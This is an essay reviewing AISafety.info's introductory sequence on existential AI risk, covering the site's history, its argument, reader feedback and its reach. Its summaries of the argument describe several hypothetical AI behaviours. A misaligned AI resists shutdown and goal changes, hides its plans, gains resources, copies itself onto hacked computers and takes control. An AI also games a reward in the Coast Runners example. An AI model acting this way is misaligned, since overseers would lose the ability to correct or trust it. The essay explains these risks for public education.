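# AISafety.info's introduction to AI risk: a fixed sequence of short articles

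## How a question-and-answer site came to write an ordered introduction

AISafety.info is a website about the risk of human extinction from advanced artificial intelligence. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, founded it, and a team of specialists and volunteers in several countries maintains it. Its legal home is Ashgro Inc, a public charity incorporated in Delaware, according to the homepage as saved in Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info* on 20 March 2026. For its first years the site consisted of separate questions and answers, which visitors explored in any order. In spring 2025 the team added two introductions that run from beginning to end: a single article, "A case for AI safety" (the short version), and a sequence of fourteen very short articles in four parts.

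The site covers less than its name suggests. AISafety.info's *What is this site about?* limits the subject to dangers on the scale of human extinction that come from future systems able to outsmart people, and that arise because an AI acts in ways its designers and users did not intend. This excludes job losses, as well as a terrorist getting a chatbot's help with a weapon. The team wants to inform readers about the risk and does not campaign for any particular policy. It also promises to reflect the views of AI safety researchers in general and, where they disagree, to try to represent all the major positions. In October 2024 it had promised only to "mention" those positions.

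A few terms recur throughout. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), has the general reasoning ability of a person and can do the same intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans in most important domains. AISafety.info's *Human-level is not the limit* compares it to a hive of thousands or millions of supergeniuses who share information instantly, and adds that even this system could not solve every problem. Alignment means making an AI system's goals match what its makers intend, and a system whose goals don't match is misaligned.

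### Questions that opened more questions

The project was first called Stampy, after its mascot. In an early post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the AISafety.info team described Stampy as a future "single point of access" to the subject. The team was still recruiting editors and told readers that the site was not yet ready to share with all their friends. Some people had warned that serious people would not take Stampy seriously enough, so the volunteers built a plainer version of the interface and planned a move to a new address. By April 2023, AISafety.info had become Stampy's "professional-looking face".

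AISafety.info's funding application from the same year, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI to all audiences*, describes the team's roles. Miles was to control quality, and Chris Canal was to lead the developers. Steven Kaas led the paid editors, and a community organiser known as plex coordinated the project. Human writers would answer the common questions. The team was building a chatbot to answer the many uncommon ones by searching a database of alignment literature and citing what it found.

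Most of the writing came out of two three-month "distillation fellowships" ("distillation" is the field's word for restating research in simpler form). For the second, from 3 July to 2 October 2023, AISafety.info offered at least five places at $2,500 a month for full-time remote work, and chose fellows mainly by what they wrote during a three-day "write-a-thon" in June. The question-and-answer format suited this way of working because a newcomer could draft one answer over a weekend and somebody else could correct it, without either needing to keep the whole argument in mind.

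Visitors saw a list of questions. Clicking on one opened its answer and brought up related questions, which opened the same way. Technical terms had a dotted underline, and hovering over one showed its definition. Someone with a single objection, such as that people could simply switch off a dangerous AI, could go straight to the answer.

On 5 October 2023 the AISafety.info team posted *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, and invited criticism. The site then had 280 answers live and hundreds more in draft. The team asked readers to report factual and logical errors first, then omissions and passages that were hard to understand. It planned a full launch later, through Miles's channel.

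One reader, who claimed no expertise in AI, got stuck on the page's opening sentence, which referred to AI systems growing "increasingly capable". The reader asked what kind of systems these were and what they were capable of. The next sentence mentioned superhuman skill without explaining how a machine would acquire it, and the one after that mentioned human extinction, where the reader expected a newcomer to give up. The team agreed that it could add more text and links there, but pointed out that an overview for all audiences will either leave gaps in its reasoning or run too long. The team did revise the page, and in April 2025 the opening of AISafety.info's *Intro to AI safety* named particular abilities: composing human-like text, playing Go, writing code and modelling how proteins fold.

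A different reader objected to the interface. Closing a question left its follow-up questions on the page, so the page grew more cluttered with every click, and the only ways to clear it were to edit the web address or click the Stampy logo. The reader also could not tell which question had led to which, and some seemed unconnected to any earlier question. The reader wanted to pick a subtopic and read everything under it, and found the design "pretty demotivating" for that purpose. The AISafety.info team conceded that the way questions folded was confusing and said it already planned to change it. On the EA Forum copy of AISafety.info's *Stampy’s AI Safety Info soft launch*, a third reader said they had wanted to build something similar with more of a "hand-holding guided experience".

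Better prose could fix the first complaint and better software the second, but a problem with the format underlies both. Someone writing a free-standing answer cannot know what the reader has already seen, so they must either repeat the background every time or assume it. On a site for all audiences, either choice will be wrong for some reader on almost every page. With a fixed order, the writer at least knows what came before.

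More experienced readers had the opposite trouble. One of them, who had no part in the project, admired the amount of material but thought the interface was "optimized for beginners", and so compiled *aisafety.info, the Table of Content* for people who wanted to move around more freely. It sorts the questions into clusters, from introductory material through objections and research agendas to careers, and a copy went up on the site itself. But a newcomer who wanted to know why anyone expects extinction would still have had to piece the argument together from several hundred answers.

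### The case for two introductions

By January 2025 the team was describing its audience in more detail. melissasamworth (2025), in *Feedback wanted! On script for an upcoming ~12 minute Rob Miles video*, wrote on the team's behalf that people who cared about other causes found most AI safety material too technical or too specific, and wanted a short, engaging overview. People already worried about AI found explaining the risk to friends "difficult, tiresome, and easy to get wrong". The team hoped to give them a link they could send instead. Stampy's first editors had said they had not reached that stage.

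The two written introductions followed within months. In AISafety.info's *Community Feedback Request*, listed under 5 May 2025 in LessWrong's *AI Safety Public Materials*, the team said it was writing for a busy layperson, "a reasonably smart member of the general public". It wanted the texts to be concise, non-combative and frank about the team's beliefs, and above all to be something people would be eager to share with friends, family and colleagues. It invited comments as short as ten words, even if only to say that talking to relatives about AI doom is weird.

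The promise of frankness is a change from the site's scope page, where the team commits to reflecting researchers' views in general. In the introductions, the team set out to say what it believes itself. Writers can do both, but only if they tell readers which views are their own.

The team started reposting the sequence on LessWrong before it asked for comments. LessWrong's *AI Alignment Intro Materials* index lists the first four articles under 16 April 2025 and two more under 28 May; the team spaced them out to avoid flooding the front page. LessWrong reserves that index for "inward facing" posts, meant for people who already accept that AI risk is a problem and want to learn more, though the sequence was written for people new to the subject.

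The team wanted someone curious about AI safety to be able to read all fourteen articles as a first introduction, which takes 42 to 70 minutes at three to five minutes each. It also wanted each article to serve as a primer on its own subtopic that people could link to without the rest, because it hoped readers would share the text. Someone arguing with a friend about one point will send the article on that point, and the friend won't have read the others.

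AISafety.info's *The road from human-level to superintelligent AI may be short*, the fourth article in the sequence, is a good example of how the writers managed this. It refers to an earlier article with the words "as discussed before" and restates in the same sentence that investment, hardware quality and software efficiency are all growing exponentially. The four reasons it gives why the road may be short make sense without any other article. Only the last lines, where the writers suggest that AI may pursue goals of its own, lead into the next one. The drawback is that anyone who reads the article alone gets the claim about exponential growth and a link, but not the evidence, which is elsewhere.

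The team does not say, in either the January post or the feedback request, that it wrote the sequence to replace the long reading lists newcomers to the field often receive. That is an inference from what the team built, though it has some support. AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety?* lists more than 150 items, and by the team's own reading times, the six top recommendations alone would take about eleven hours. The whole sequence takes about one. But the team kept the list, and in AISafety.info's *Intro to AI safety*, the opening text of the sequence, it calls the articles a rough overview and refers readers to the rest of the site for detail. The evidence shows at most that the sequence spares newcomers the job of choosing where to begin.

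### The short version

AISafety.info's other introduction, *A case for AI safety*, is for people who will not spend even an hour on the subject. It takes about 16 minutes to read. The team wants it to give people a decent picture of the risk even if it is the only article they ever read, and chose a more narrative style to draw them in.

In April 2025, the introduction had seven parts, each with its own heading. The first describes companies spending billions to reach AGI, perhaps within a decade. The second explains that engineers grow modern AI through training instead of designing it line by line, so nobody understands how the finished system produces its outputs. The third explains why a small error in a system's goals matters more as the system becomes more capable, and the fourth why a misaligned AI might try to take control. The fifth explains how a takeover could lead to extinction,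 the sixth lists prominent scientists and executives who are worried, and the last describes the race between companies and between nations.

The introduction relies mainly on two examples, one of them real. Researchers trained an AI to get a high score in Coast Runners, a boat-racing video game, and expected it to learn to win races. Instead it learned to circle endlessly, collecting power-ups, because the training rewarded score rather than winning. AISafety.info concedes that cases like this are not very worrying in themselves. The example shows that the goal researchers specify can differ in practice from the one they intend, but not how large that difference will be in later systems.

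The other example is a thought experiment that the writers call contrived. Somebody gives a superintelligent AI the single goal of making sure they never run out of coffee. The AI begins by ordering supplies. Deliveries might fail, so it secures its own transport. A changing climate threatens the harvest, so it acquires land and tries to control the weather. It also prevents people from interfering, because they might switch it off or change its goal. Each step requires more power, though the goal doesn't mention it. This is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give a capable agent the same reasons to gain resources and resist interference. The writers then repeat the exercise with a more realistic goal, reducing global conflict, and the AI ends up controlling armies, banks and communications.

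The article's claims about extinction get stronger as it goes on. Under the title, the writers say smarter-than-human AI "could lead to human extinction". By the fifth part the heading is "AI Takeover Leads to Human Extinction", and they compare humanity to a novice who will inevitably lose to a chess grandmaster. These statements are compatible, since the firm ones apply only if somebody deploys a misaligned superintelligence, but a reader in a hurry could easily miss that condition. The firm claim is also worded more strongly than the writers' argument supports. They argue that an AI might remove people who could oppose it, as farmers remove pests, or crowd them out, as *Homo sapiens* crowded out other hominids. These analogies make extinction a believable outcome of losing control but not a certain one, since many species survive alongside humans who have never shared their interests.

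All this meets the aim of frankness. It is also mostly non-combative, since the writers attack nobody, though phrases such as "Read that again" and "game over for humanity" are rather forceful for a text meant for the family group chat. The writers follow the policy on disagreement less well. They give dissenters one sentence, which says that some think AGI is many decades away and others think people can control it like any other technology. They name no dissenters and give none of their arguments, but name eight worried scientists and executives in the same part of the article. The paragraph ends by saying that nobody can reasonably dismiss the risk as a fringe concern any more, and the next line refers to a "growing consensus among experts".

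The team could fairly defend almost any other article by saying that its policy covers the whole site, which has many pages on objections. That defence doesn't work for this article, because it is for people who read nothing else and will never reach those pages. The writers stay closer to their rule on advocacy. They report that a growing group of people favours slowing or stopping AI development, and they hope for the collective will to "demand better safeguards", but they recommend no specific measure.

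The AISafety.info team said in its 2023 funding application that its work might backfire by convincing readers that AI is powerful but not that alignment is hard. Two of the short version's seven parts explain why alignment is hard, which looks like a sensible precaution whether or not the writers had that worry in mind.

### The homepage in March 2026

By 20 March 2026, according to the copy held by Longterm Wiki, the homepage opened with two short sentences saying that smarter-than-human AI may come soon and that it could lead to human extinction. Two entry points followed, "Wait, AI will do what?" for visitors new to the idea and "I need more arguments" for those who knew it but had doubts. A chatbot, now called Stampy, appeared lower down with a warning to verify its sources, above the "advanced sections" on predictions, alignment research and governance.

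The team had placed direct links to four articles under the second entrance. They cover the speed of AI progress, why AI systems may come to have goals, how AI could defeat humanity in a conflict, and how worried the experts are. Only the first article starts the sequence, so a visitor who picks any of the others begins partway through an argument.

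## What the fourteen articles argue, step by step

AISafety.info starts by summing up the sequence's four parts: AI systems far smarter than people may arrive soon, they may end up opposed to humanity, the consequences could be as serious as human extinction, and "we need to get our act together". Articles 1 to 9 form a chain that contains most of the argument. Articles 10 and 11 cover what advanced AI could do, for better or worse, even if people stay in control. The last three cover how worried the experts are, what humanity is doing about the risk, and how a reader could help.

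Each article ends on the question or claim that the next one takes up. The first, for example, ends with the question of whether current trends will take AI to the human level, which is the subject of the second. The writers also hedge, and about half the titles contain the word "may".

The uncertainty in those hedges compounds because the conclusion depends on about six claims: that superintelligence will arrive, that it will pursue goals, that these will differ from human goals, that the difference will lead to conflict, that the AI will win, and that its victory will be permanent. If a reader gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has about a 26% chance of being true. At 50% per step, the chance is under 2%. A reader can therefore find every article plausible and still think catastrophe unlikely. The team doesn't attempt a calculation like this, and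 its case for action doesn't require a high probability, since even a 2% chance of losing everything would be a good reason to act.

### From today's AI to superintelligence

In the first article, AISafety.info attributes recent progress to exponential growth in spending, hardware quality, software efficiency and the amount of training data. AI systems have become more general as well as more capable. A single language model can hold a conversation, tutor a student and play decent chess, which it learned from transcripts of games.

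The second article is about whether human-level AI could come within decades, or perhaps a few years. It first extrapolates from recent progress. AI took only a few years to go from answering science questions at high-school level to PhD level, so a few more years might close the remaining gap. The article then describes quantitative models, in which forecasters estimate how much computing power it would take to train a human-level system, for instance by comparison with biology, and when developers will have that much. Finally, it cites experts. Even Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist who doubts that current approaches will get there fast, has said that "very far" may mean several years.

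The writers conclude from this only that it is reasonable to plan for the possibility. The evidence supports that conclusion, but it wouldn't support a date. They think the necessary computing power is probably no more than ten orders of magnitude away, which allows for a gap as large as a factor of ten billion.

Article 3 argues that AI progress need not stop at the human level. It points out that evolution can't plan ahead and that humans are just the first generally intelligent design that worked. A human head has to fit through the birth canal, while an AI could fill a warehouse. Signals can travel millions of times faster in a computer than in a brain, although an AI would need a million times as much computation per second to think a million times faster. AI systems can also copy themselves like files, and engineers can edit them. This is the easiest of the first four articles to accept,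 because it requires only that the human brain is not the best possible mind.

How quickly AI would pass the human level is harder to judge. In the fourth article, AISafety.info suggests that human intelligence may cover only a small part of the possible range, so AI would cross that part quickly, as it did in chess and Go. New insights could also produce a sudden jump, as the Manhattan Project did in the power of bombs. The writers give most weight to a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The comparison with chess and Go is weak in one respect, because a program can play itself millions of times and every game has a clear result, while physical processes limit the speed of many experiments in science and engineering. The feedback loop doesn't depend on that comparison, and the writers claim only that even the slower scenarios under discussion take years, not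 centuries.

### Whose goals?

The fourth article ends with the claim that AI is "likely to pursue goals of its own", though the title of the next, AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals*, is more cautious. That article distinguishes tools, which carry out people's broad directions, from agents, which act autonomously to bring about some futures rather than others. The writers expect people to build agents because it is easy and profitable. Anyone with a good planning tool can turn it into an agent by telling it to keep finding actions that make some goal more likely, and to carry them out. Once the tool plans much better than people do, a company that keeps a person in the loop will lose out to one that doesn't. Even if most developers stick to tools, somebody will build an agent just for fun.

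These are good reasons to expect agents, but not yet agents with goals of their own, because in the simplest recipe a person chooses the goal. The danger depends on whether the AI ends up with the goal the person intended, which is the subject of article 6, *AI's goals may not match ours*.

The writers begin by separating two meanings of alignment. For today's chatbots, it usually means controlling visible behaviour, such as stopping a model from using slurs, and companies mostly manage this despite occasional "jailbreaks". Aligning a system much smarter than its makers is a different problem, because they may be unable to check its work or control it. The system would have to value the right things at a deep level, and its concepts would have to keep their meaning in situations far outside its training. Nobody knows how to achieve this. The writers add that people may get only one chance,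 since a superintelligence with the wrong goals may resist any attempt to correct it.

A LessWrong reader asked, "Do we really want AI's goals to be perfectly aligned with ours?" The reader imagined a superintelligence that studies all human knowledge, adopts the teachings of Jesus, and sets out to redistribute wealth, dismantle weapons, cut back industry and abolish borders. The reader thought humanity would fight it, because people's actions show that they want to wage war and hoard wealth, whatever they claim.

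Three articles later, AISafety.info's *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic* responds that alignment needn't freeze what people currently want. Humanity has changed its moral views before and may come to reject some of today's. But an AI doesn't start reflecting on morality just because it is good at achieving goals, so somebody would have to align it to do that or use it for that purpose. This answers much of the objection, because the AI the reader imagines already cares about human ethical ideas, and the hard part is getting an AI to care about them at all. It doesn't settle whose goals the AI should follow, which matters because an AI that does exactly what its makers intend could still do harm if their intentions are bad.

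### From an orange-peeling robot to a chess grandmaster

*Different goals may bring AI into conflict with us*, the seventh article, explains why we should expect a misaligned AI to come into conflict with humans, though it might instead go off and do its own thing while its makers try again. The article uses the example of Peelie, a robot that cares only about peeling oranges and always makes whatever decision leads to the most peeled oranges.

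Peelie has reason to remove objects that might block its supply of oranges, and to get money for oranges and knives. It has reason to persuade people never to turn it off, because it can't peel oranges while it is off. It should also prevent anyone from changing its goal, because it would peel fewer oranges if it started peeling lemons. A smarter AI with the same goal would help, so Peelie should build one. It should seize control of the building as a precaution, and then of the country, in case people there would stop it from seizing the building. And it should hide all these plans, since people who knew about them might interfere.

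Peelie is another example of instrumental convergence, like the AI in the short version that must never let the coffee run out. An agent pursues its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals because they help it achieve the final ones. Agents with different final goals tend to share instrumental goals, so hardly any of the argument depends on the example being about oranges. The AI could harm people without being conscious or hating them, simply because they are in its way.

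The writers call Peelie an illustration and say people are unlikely to build such a powerful machine that cares about only one thing. But they argue that the same idea applies to any strong optimizer whose goals differ from human ones, however complicated those goals are. The example is persuasive partly because Peelie wants the maximum number of oranges. It will seize a country to improve its orange supply slightly because it gives no weight to anything else. A system that stopped at a reasonable number of oranges, or that also valued other things, would have less reason to go so far.

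One reader made a version of this point, asking why a superintelligence couldn't hold several values, for example if Peelie had a second goal of not harming humans. The AISafety.info team replied that a key question is whether a typical goal-directed superintelligence would place any significant value on humans. The team agreed that if it would, "that greatly reduces the threat", and referred the reader back to article 6.

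That is a fair answer, and it shows how much the argument depends on article 6. Instrumental convergence explains why an AI that doesn't care about people would be dangerous, but not why an AI wouldn't care about them. A second goal also has to be the right one. An AI could keep everyone locked up in perfect health and count that as avoiding harm, unless its concept of harm matched the human one in situations that nobody had trained it for. Article 7 could have explained this, but it only mentions that people have proposed forbidding certain kinds of action and reports, without giving reasons, that alignment researchers don't think the solutions so far are enough to contain a superintelligence.

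The writers acknowledge that an AI gains from contesting human control only if it succeeds, so the argument in article 7 also needs a reason to think that it could. They end the article by suggesting that an AI much smarter than people may not find it hard to remove them. AISafety.info's eighth article, *AI can win a conflict against us*, argues for that claim, though its title uses "can" instead of "may".

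The writers start with an AI that has realized it could achieve its aims by controlling the world. If it is weak, it might just obey. If it is about as powerful as humanity, it might make deals. It might attempt a takeover only if it is capable enough. They then compare humans with chimpanzees, who are physically stronger but would lose a war against humanity even with equal numbers.

The next comparison is with chess. Someone playing against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen can predict that he will win but not the exact moves he will use, because anyone who could reliably predict those would be as good as he is. In the same way, the writers argue, people can expect a superintelligence to beat them without knowing how. They add that this works only where there are enough possible strategies for a better player to find surprising ones, and they think the real world is complex enough. An AI could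 make money on financial markets, persuade or pay people to help, hack into computers and copy itself onto them, and develop new weapons. It could do several of these at once, along with other things that nobody has thought of.

The chess example is a good reply to anyone who refuses to worry until they hear the AI's exact plan, but it is weaker evidence that the AI would win. Chess players start with equal pieces, and a grandmaster who gives up his queen and both rooks can lose to a decent club player. A superintelligence would also start at a disadvantage, because it would be running on computers that people own and power. The articles list ways it could make up for this, and each looks possible, but neither the chess example nor the chimpanzee comparison shows how large a disadvantage intelligence can overcome.

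People can also test AI before releasing it, which chimpanzees could not do with humans. But if a weak AI obeys because it is weak, and an AI with different goals has reason to hide them, then good behaviour in early tests is weak evidence of what the system will do once it is stronger. This is another reason to take seriously the claim in article 6 that people may have only one chance.

In a footnote to article 8, the writers set aside the possibility of several powerful misaligned AIs. Such AIs might keep one another in check, and humans might "end up okay". Or they might team up against humanity and share control, which would be much like a fight against a single AI. Researchers disagree about how likely each outcome is. The copy AISafety.info posted on LessWrong doesn't have this footnote.

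The possibility of several powerful AI systems deserves more room, because several companies are building advanced AI at the same time and a world with only one such system is far from certain. Elsewhere on the site, *Why would misaligned AI pose a threat that we can't deal with?* says that relying on competition between misaligned agents has "deep problems". The site's chimpanzee example suggests one of them, since humans have fought one another throughout history and chimpanzees have gained little from it.

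### What would follow

Article 9 argues that losing control to an AI would be permanent. Pandemics, environmental disasters and even nuclear wars could kill billions of people, but would probably leave survivors to rebuild. An AI that takes control for its own long-term purposes would keep that control and go on reshaping the world. It might kill people deliberately, for instance because they could build a rival AI, or make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of capturing all the sun's energy or using the Earth's surface for building materials. Even if people survived, their future would probably be far worse than it could have been. The writers think the AI's own civilization would be little consolation, since joy and consciousness are unlikely to be useful for its projects.

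The claim that a takeover would be permanent depends largely on the AI having "long-term purposes". An AI with a short-term goal might do great damage and then have no reason to hold on to power. If a weaker system tried to take over and failed, people might recover and learn from it. The articles make a strong case about an AI that plans far ahead and wins completely, but they don't show that every dangerous AI would be like that.

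The next article, *Advanced AI is a big deal even if we don't lose control*, goes beyond AISafety.info's usual subject. Criminals or terrorists could use AI to design bioweapons. A few companies could gain enormous power, or a government could build a permanent totalitarian state. AI could put many people out of work while creating great wealth, and conscious AI systems, if they ever exist, might deserve moral consideration. Somebody could also lock in moral values by accident. These dangers matter for the objection about human goals because several of them could arise from an AI that does exactly what its makers want.

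Article 11, *If we get things right, AI could have huge benefits*, describes the good that AI's power could also do. The writers confidently expect better technology in fields such as medicine and energy, economic growth, and robots that do much of people's manual labour. They consider it more speculative that AI could end disease, ageing and poverty or help colonize the galaxy. These benefits don't add to the case that AI is dangerous, but they explain why people who take the danger seriously might still want to build it, which could reasonably baffle a reader who had seen only the first nine articles.

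### What the experts think

The case so far is non-technical, so a reader might wonder whether technical experts agree with it. An early version of the twelfth article, AISafety.info's *Experts are highly concerned*, begins with the people building AI. The founders of all the main frontier companies signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization at 10 to 25%.

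An obvious objection is that company leaders are hyping their products. The writers call that "an extraordinary claim", because companies rarely benefit from saying that what they sell can cause huge harm. They think it more likely that the leaders believe what they say. But leaders who warn that their product could overpower humanity are also telling investors that it will be extremely powerful. The same article has better evidence that the warnings are sincere. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in 2015, years before OpenAI had a chatbot to sell. The writers note that he has said less about the dangers recently.

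The writers also cite researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk. He has put it above 50%, but lowers his estimate to 10 to 20% because others disagree. Yoshua Bengio, another of the field's most cited researchers, has said 20%. The writers acknowledge that many people disagree, and name LeCun and Andrew Ng as leading scientists who dismiss existential risk from AI. In the short version, they name no dissenters. They don't give either man's reasons, although in article 2 they quote LeCun on timing, where his words support their case.

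The article cites a median estimate of 30% for the chance of existential disaster from misaligned AI, from a 2021 survey of researchers who specialize in the subject, *Existential risk from AI survey results*. The question asked about the chance that the future will be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent this and one other question to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and a few other organisations, and 44 replied. He warned against drawing strong conclusions, since people's views may have affected whether they replied.

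MIRI's own respondents gave a median of 70%, but without them and the people who named no employer, the median was still 26%. A similar survey of 75 specialists produced a median of only 10%, even though its question also covered the misuse of AI, which should have raised the answers. The two surveys went to different mixes of organisations, and respondents to the second chose from a list with fourteen options below 10%. Differences like these can move the median a lot in groups this small.

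The think tank AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group of 2,778 researchers who had published peer-reviewed work on AI, according to IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024). AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similar was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one. Few people dropped out partway, so missing answers are unlikely to explain the result.

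Part of the gap between 5% and 30% comes from differences between the questions. One specialist in the MIRI employee's survey complained that "drastically less" might include a great future that could have been far better, which is very different from extinction. The rest of the gap probably comes largely from who answered. People who expect AI to go badly are more likely to make a career of preventing it, so a survey of that field will tend to produce high numbers. They have also thought about the question for longer than most AI researchers, so their answers deserve some weight, but 30% is a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe. The writers do say that the figure comes from specialists, but they should have given the 5% beside it. Including it would hardly have weakened their case, because a 5% chance of extinction is already alarming.

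### No real plan

The twelfth article ends with the observation that all this concern has not led to coherent measures. Article 13 covers the reasons and the wider strategic situation, which the team summarizes by saying that humanity "doesn't have a real plan". In the short version, the writers similarly complain that society and its regulations remain focused on what AI can do now rather than on the systems that may come in the next few years.

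Several AI companies have safety plans, but this is compatible with the claim that humanity has no real plan. AISafety.info's *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) describes the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which all take the same approach. Each company promises to test its models for dangerous capabilities during development and to add safeguards if it finds any. These policies may make a particular model safer, but they don't bind less careful competitors. They also depend on tests revealing the danger, which is hard to ensure if a capable AI has reason to hide its intentions.

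The last article is about what the reader can do, and it again uses "may": "you may be able to help". The site has a separate section with practical advice. AISafety.info's *Join a community* suggests local AI safety groups or, where there are none, effective altruism or rationalist groups. It also lists online communities, some of which run volunteer projects or organize protests.

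## Readers' responses, reach and upkeep

When the AISafety.info team asked for comments on its two introductions in May 2025, it expected the articles to get between a few thousand and tens of thousands of views. Miles was making a video to go with them, and the team expected many of the readers to come from YouTube. It predicted "a big influx of viewers" who would share the text if they found it useful.

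### The video and the visitors

As far as is known, that video has not come out. *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated fundraising appeal by Stampy's AI Safety Info that was still online in May 2026, included "finishing a video with Rob Miles" among the projects the team had committed to complete. The team may have finished it since then, but it had been promising a launch video since 2023, when Steven Kaas mentioned one in a comment on AISafety.info's funding application.

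When someone asked how many people visited the site, how long they stayed and what sort of people they were, Kaas gave only one number, 15,000 unique visitors in the previous 30 days. He doubted that it was a good guide to the longer term. The team had done little at that point to attract attention. The figure covers the whole question-and-answer site and predates both introductions by more than a year, so it cannot show how many people read them. The 2025 forecast looks modest by comparison, since the old site would have drawn a similar number of people within a few months without any video.

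Even a current visitor count wouldn't show how many people reached the fourteenth article, or whether the argument made sense to them. The team knew of better methods, and in 2023 it planned to use A/B testing, which shows different visitors different versions of a page and compares what they do. In March 2026 the team asked visitors to take a three-minute survey to "help inform our strategy and priorities", according to Longterm Wiki's saved copy of the homepage. Such a survey mostly reaches people who like the site enough to respond, and misses those who gave up early.

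By then the team was short of money. Its fundraising appeal begins, "Stampy is about to die." The team usually spent about $12,000 a month but had cut this to $6,000 and was working with a skeleton crew. It asked for $40,000, enough for three to four months. By February 2026, Stampy's AI Safety Info had raised $375 from five supporters, one of whom praised Miles's videos and said Stampy also looked promising. By May the total was $395, enough for about two days at the reduced rate.

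That total is a poor guide to the site's whole income, because the team has relied mainly on grants. By 2023 it had received about $100,000 from two funders for its writing fellowships. More important for the sequence, the team had committed to finishing the video and an improved chatbot, and said it would write more articles only if it got more money, without mentioning updates to the old ones.

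### What the forum scores measure

The team reposted the first six articles on LessWrong and the EA Forum. The posts' scores come from LessWrong's index of introductory materials, as of May 2026, and the EA Forum's similar list, *AI safety resources and materials*, as of September. A post's score, in points, is the votes for it minus the votes against it, with established members' votes counting for more.

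| Article | LessWrong points | LessWrong comments | EA Forum points | EA Forum comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing fast | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| AI may attain human-level soon | 11 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Human-level is not the limit | 23 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| The road from human-level to superintelligent AI may be short | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| AI may pursue goals | 13 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI's goals may not match ours | 14 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

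These scores are low. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction from 2016, had 143 points on the same LessWrong list. But forum members had responded to the team's earlier posts. In April 2023 Kaas started an EA Forum thread for basic questions about AI safety, which got 111 points and 173 comments, and Miles's announcement of a distillation fellowship got 80 points. Members could ask or answer questions in the thread and apply for the fellowship, but a two-minute article explaining that AI is advancing fast offered them very little that was new.

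Forum regulars are a poor sample of the people the team was writing for. Most of them have met the argument many times, and they vote partly on what they want to see more of on the forum, which has little to do with whether a newcomer would understand the text. Most of the intended readers have no forum account, and those who follow a friend's link to AISafety.info never see the forum copy. An article with a score of two points on the forum could therefore be working very well or very badly for the general public.

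Algon, a member of the AISafety.info team, told an EA Forum reader that the articles were "handy links to share with people confused about some point" of AI safety. Some people on the forum might fit that description, but Algon conceded that the team had not positioned them correctly and that the articles might not suit the forum.

Regulars are much better than newcomers at finding mistakes. One pointed out that Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast future events, does not collect expert predictions. AISafety.info agreed that it would be wrong to call the forecasts expert predictions and promised to clarify the article. It proposed a footnote saying that most Metaculus forecasters are not specialists but that the site's track record compares well with that of many AI experts.

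There is also some evidence of use outside the forums. In November 2025, *AI Safety and Why It Matters*, a page on the website of the local group Durham AI Safety, explained the subject under four headings that match the four parts of the sequence almost word for word. The page still carried a notice that the site was under construction. The text under the headings is nearly the same too, but some of it is stronger. The consequences "could be catastrophic" rather than "could be major", and superintelligent AI has "a good chance" of following soon after human-level AI, where the original summary has "may". The group may have made these changes itself or copied a different version of the summary.

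### Where to put the objections

The longest discussion under the team's request for feedback was about layout. The commenter who started it had not had time to review the articles, but argued that people have so many different objections to the idea of AI risk that nobody would finish an article answering them all, and that leaving out a reader's "pet objection" would fail to persuade that reader. The commenter suggested collapsible sections, which show only a title until the reader clicks on them.

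The team liked the idea but asked which parts of the introductions the commenter would collapse, and whether this would differ from using long footnotes or linking to other pages. The commenter replied that a collapsible section has a visible title, so even readers who never open it learn that the writers have an answer. The commenter thought most readers see a footnote as something they can safely skip, and that a link interrupts the reading, though it makes sense for a detour few readers will want. As good examples, the commenter cited a course by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety online, and the essays of Holden Karnofsky, who often folds in short recaps of earlier pieces.

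Article 8's footnote on several powerful AIs supports the point about titles. A collapsible section called "What if there are several AIs?" would have taken up one line and shown doubtful readers that the team had thought about the question. A collapsible recap could also give background to people who are sent a single article, while keeping the main text short.

The team knew from complaints about the original site's interface that too much folding can also cause problems. When another participant offered an example of extreme folding, the commenter thought some people would love it but that it would be too much for a general audience. A list of ten folded objections might also give a newcomer doubts they didn't have before. That would be a reason to fold only the most common objections, and the team would first need to find out what its readers object to.

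### How the first article has aged

Most of the sequence doesn't depend on the current state of AI. The example of Peelie, the orange-peeling robot, works as well in 2026 as it did in 2025. *AI is advancing fast* is more likely to go out of date because it supports its title with growth rates. The writers took these from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, in April 2025, and warned in a footnote that the figures would probably change.

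According to AISafety.info, spending on AI grows 2.6 times a year, and the amount of computation that a dollar buys grows 1.35 times. Multiplying these gives the growth in computing power:

2.6 × 1.35 ≈ 3.5 times a year.

Software improves as well, so that each year developers need only about a third as much computing power to reach the same level of performance. Including this gives the growth in what the writers call "effective computing power":

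3.5 × 3 ≈ 10.5 times a year.

The writers also say that the data used to train language models triples every year. Multiplying this figure with the others would count the same growth twice, because developers use some of the extra computing power to process more data.

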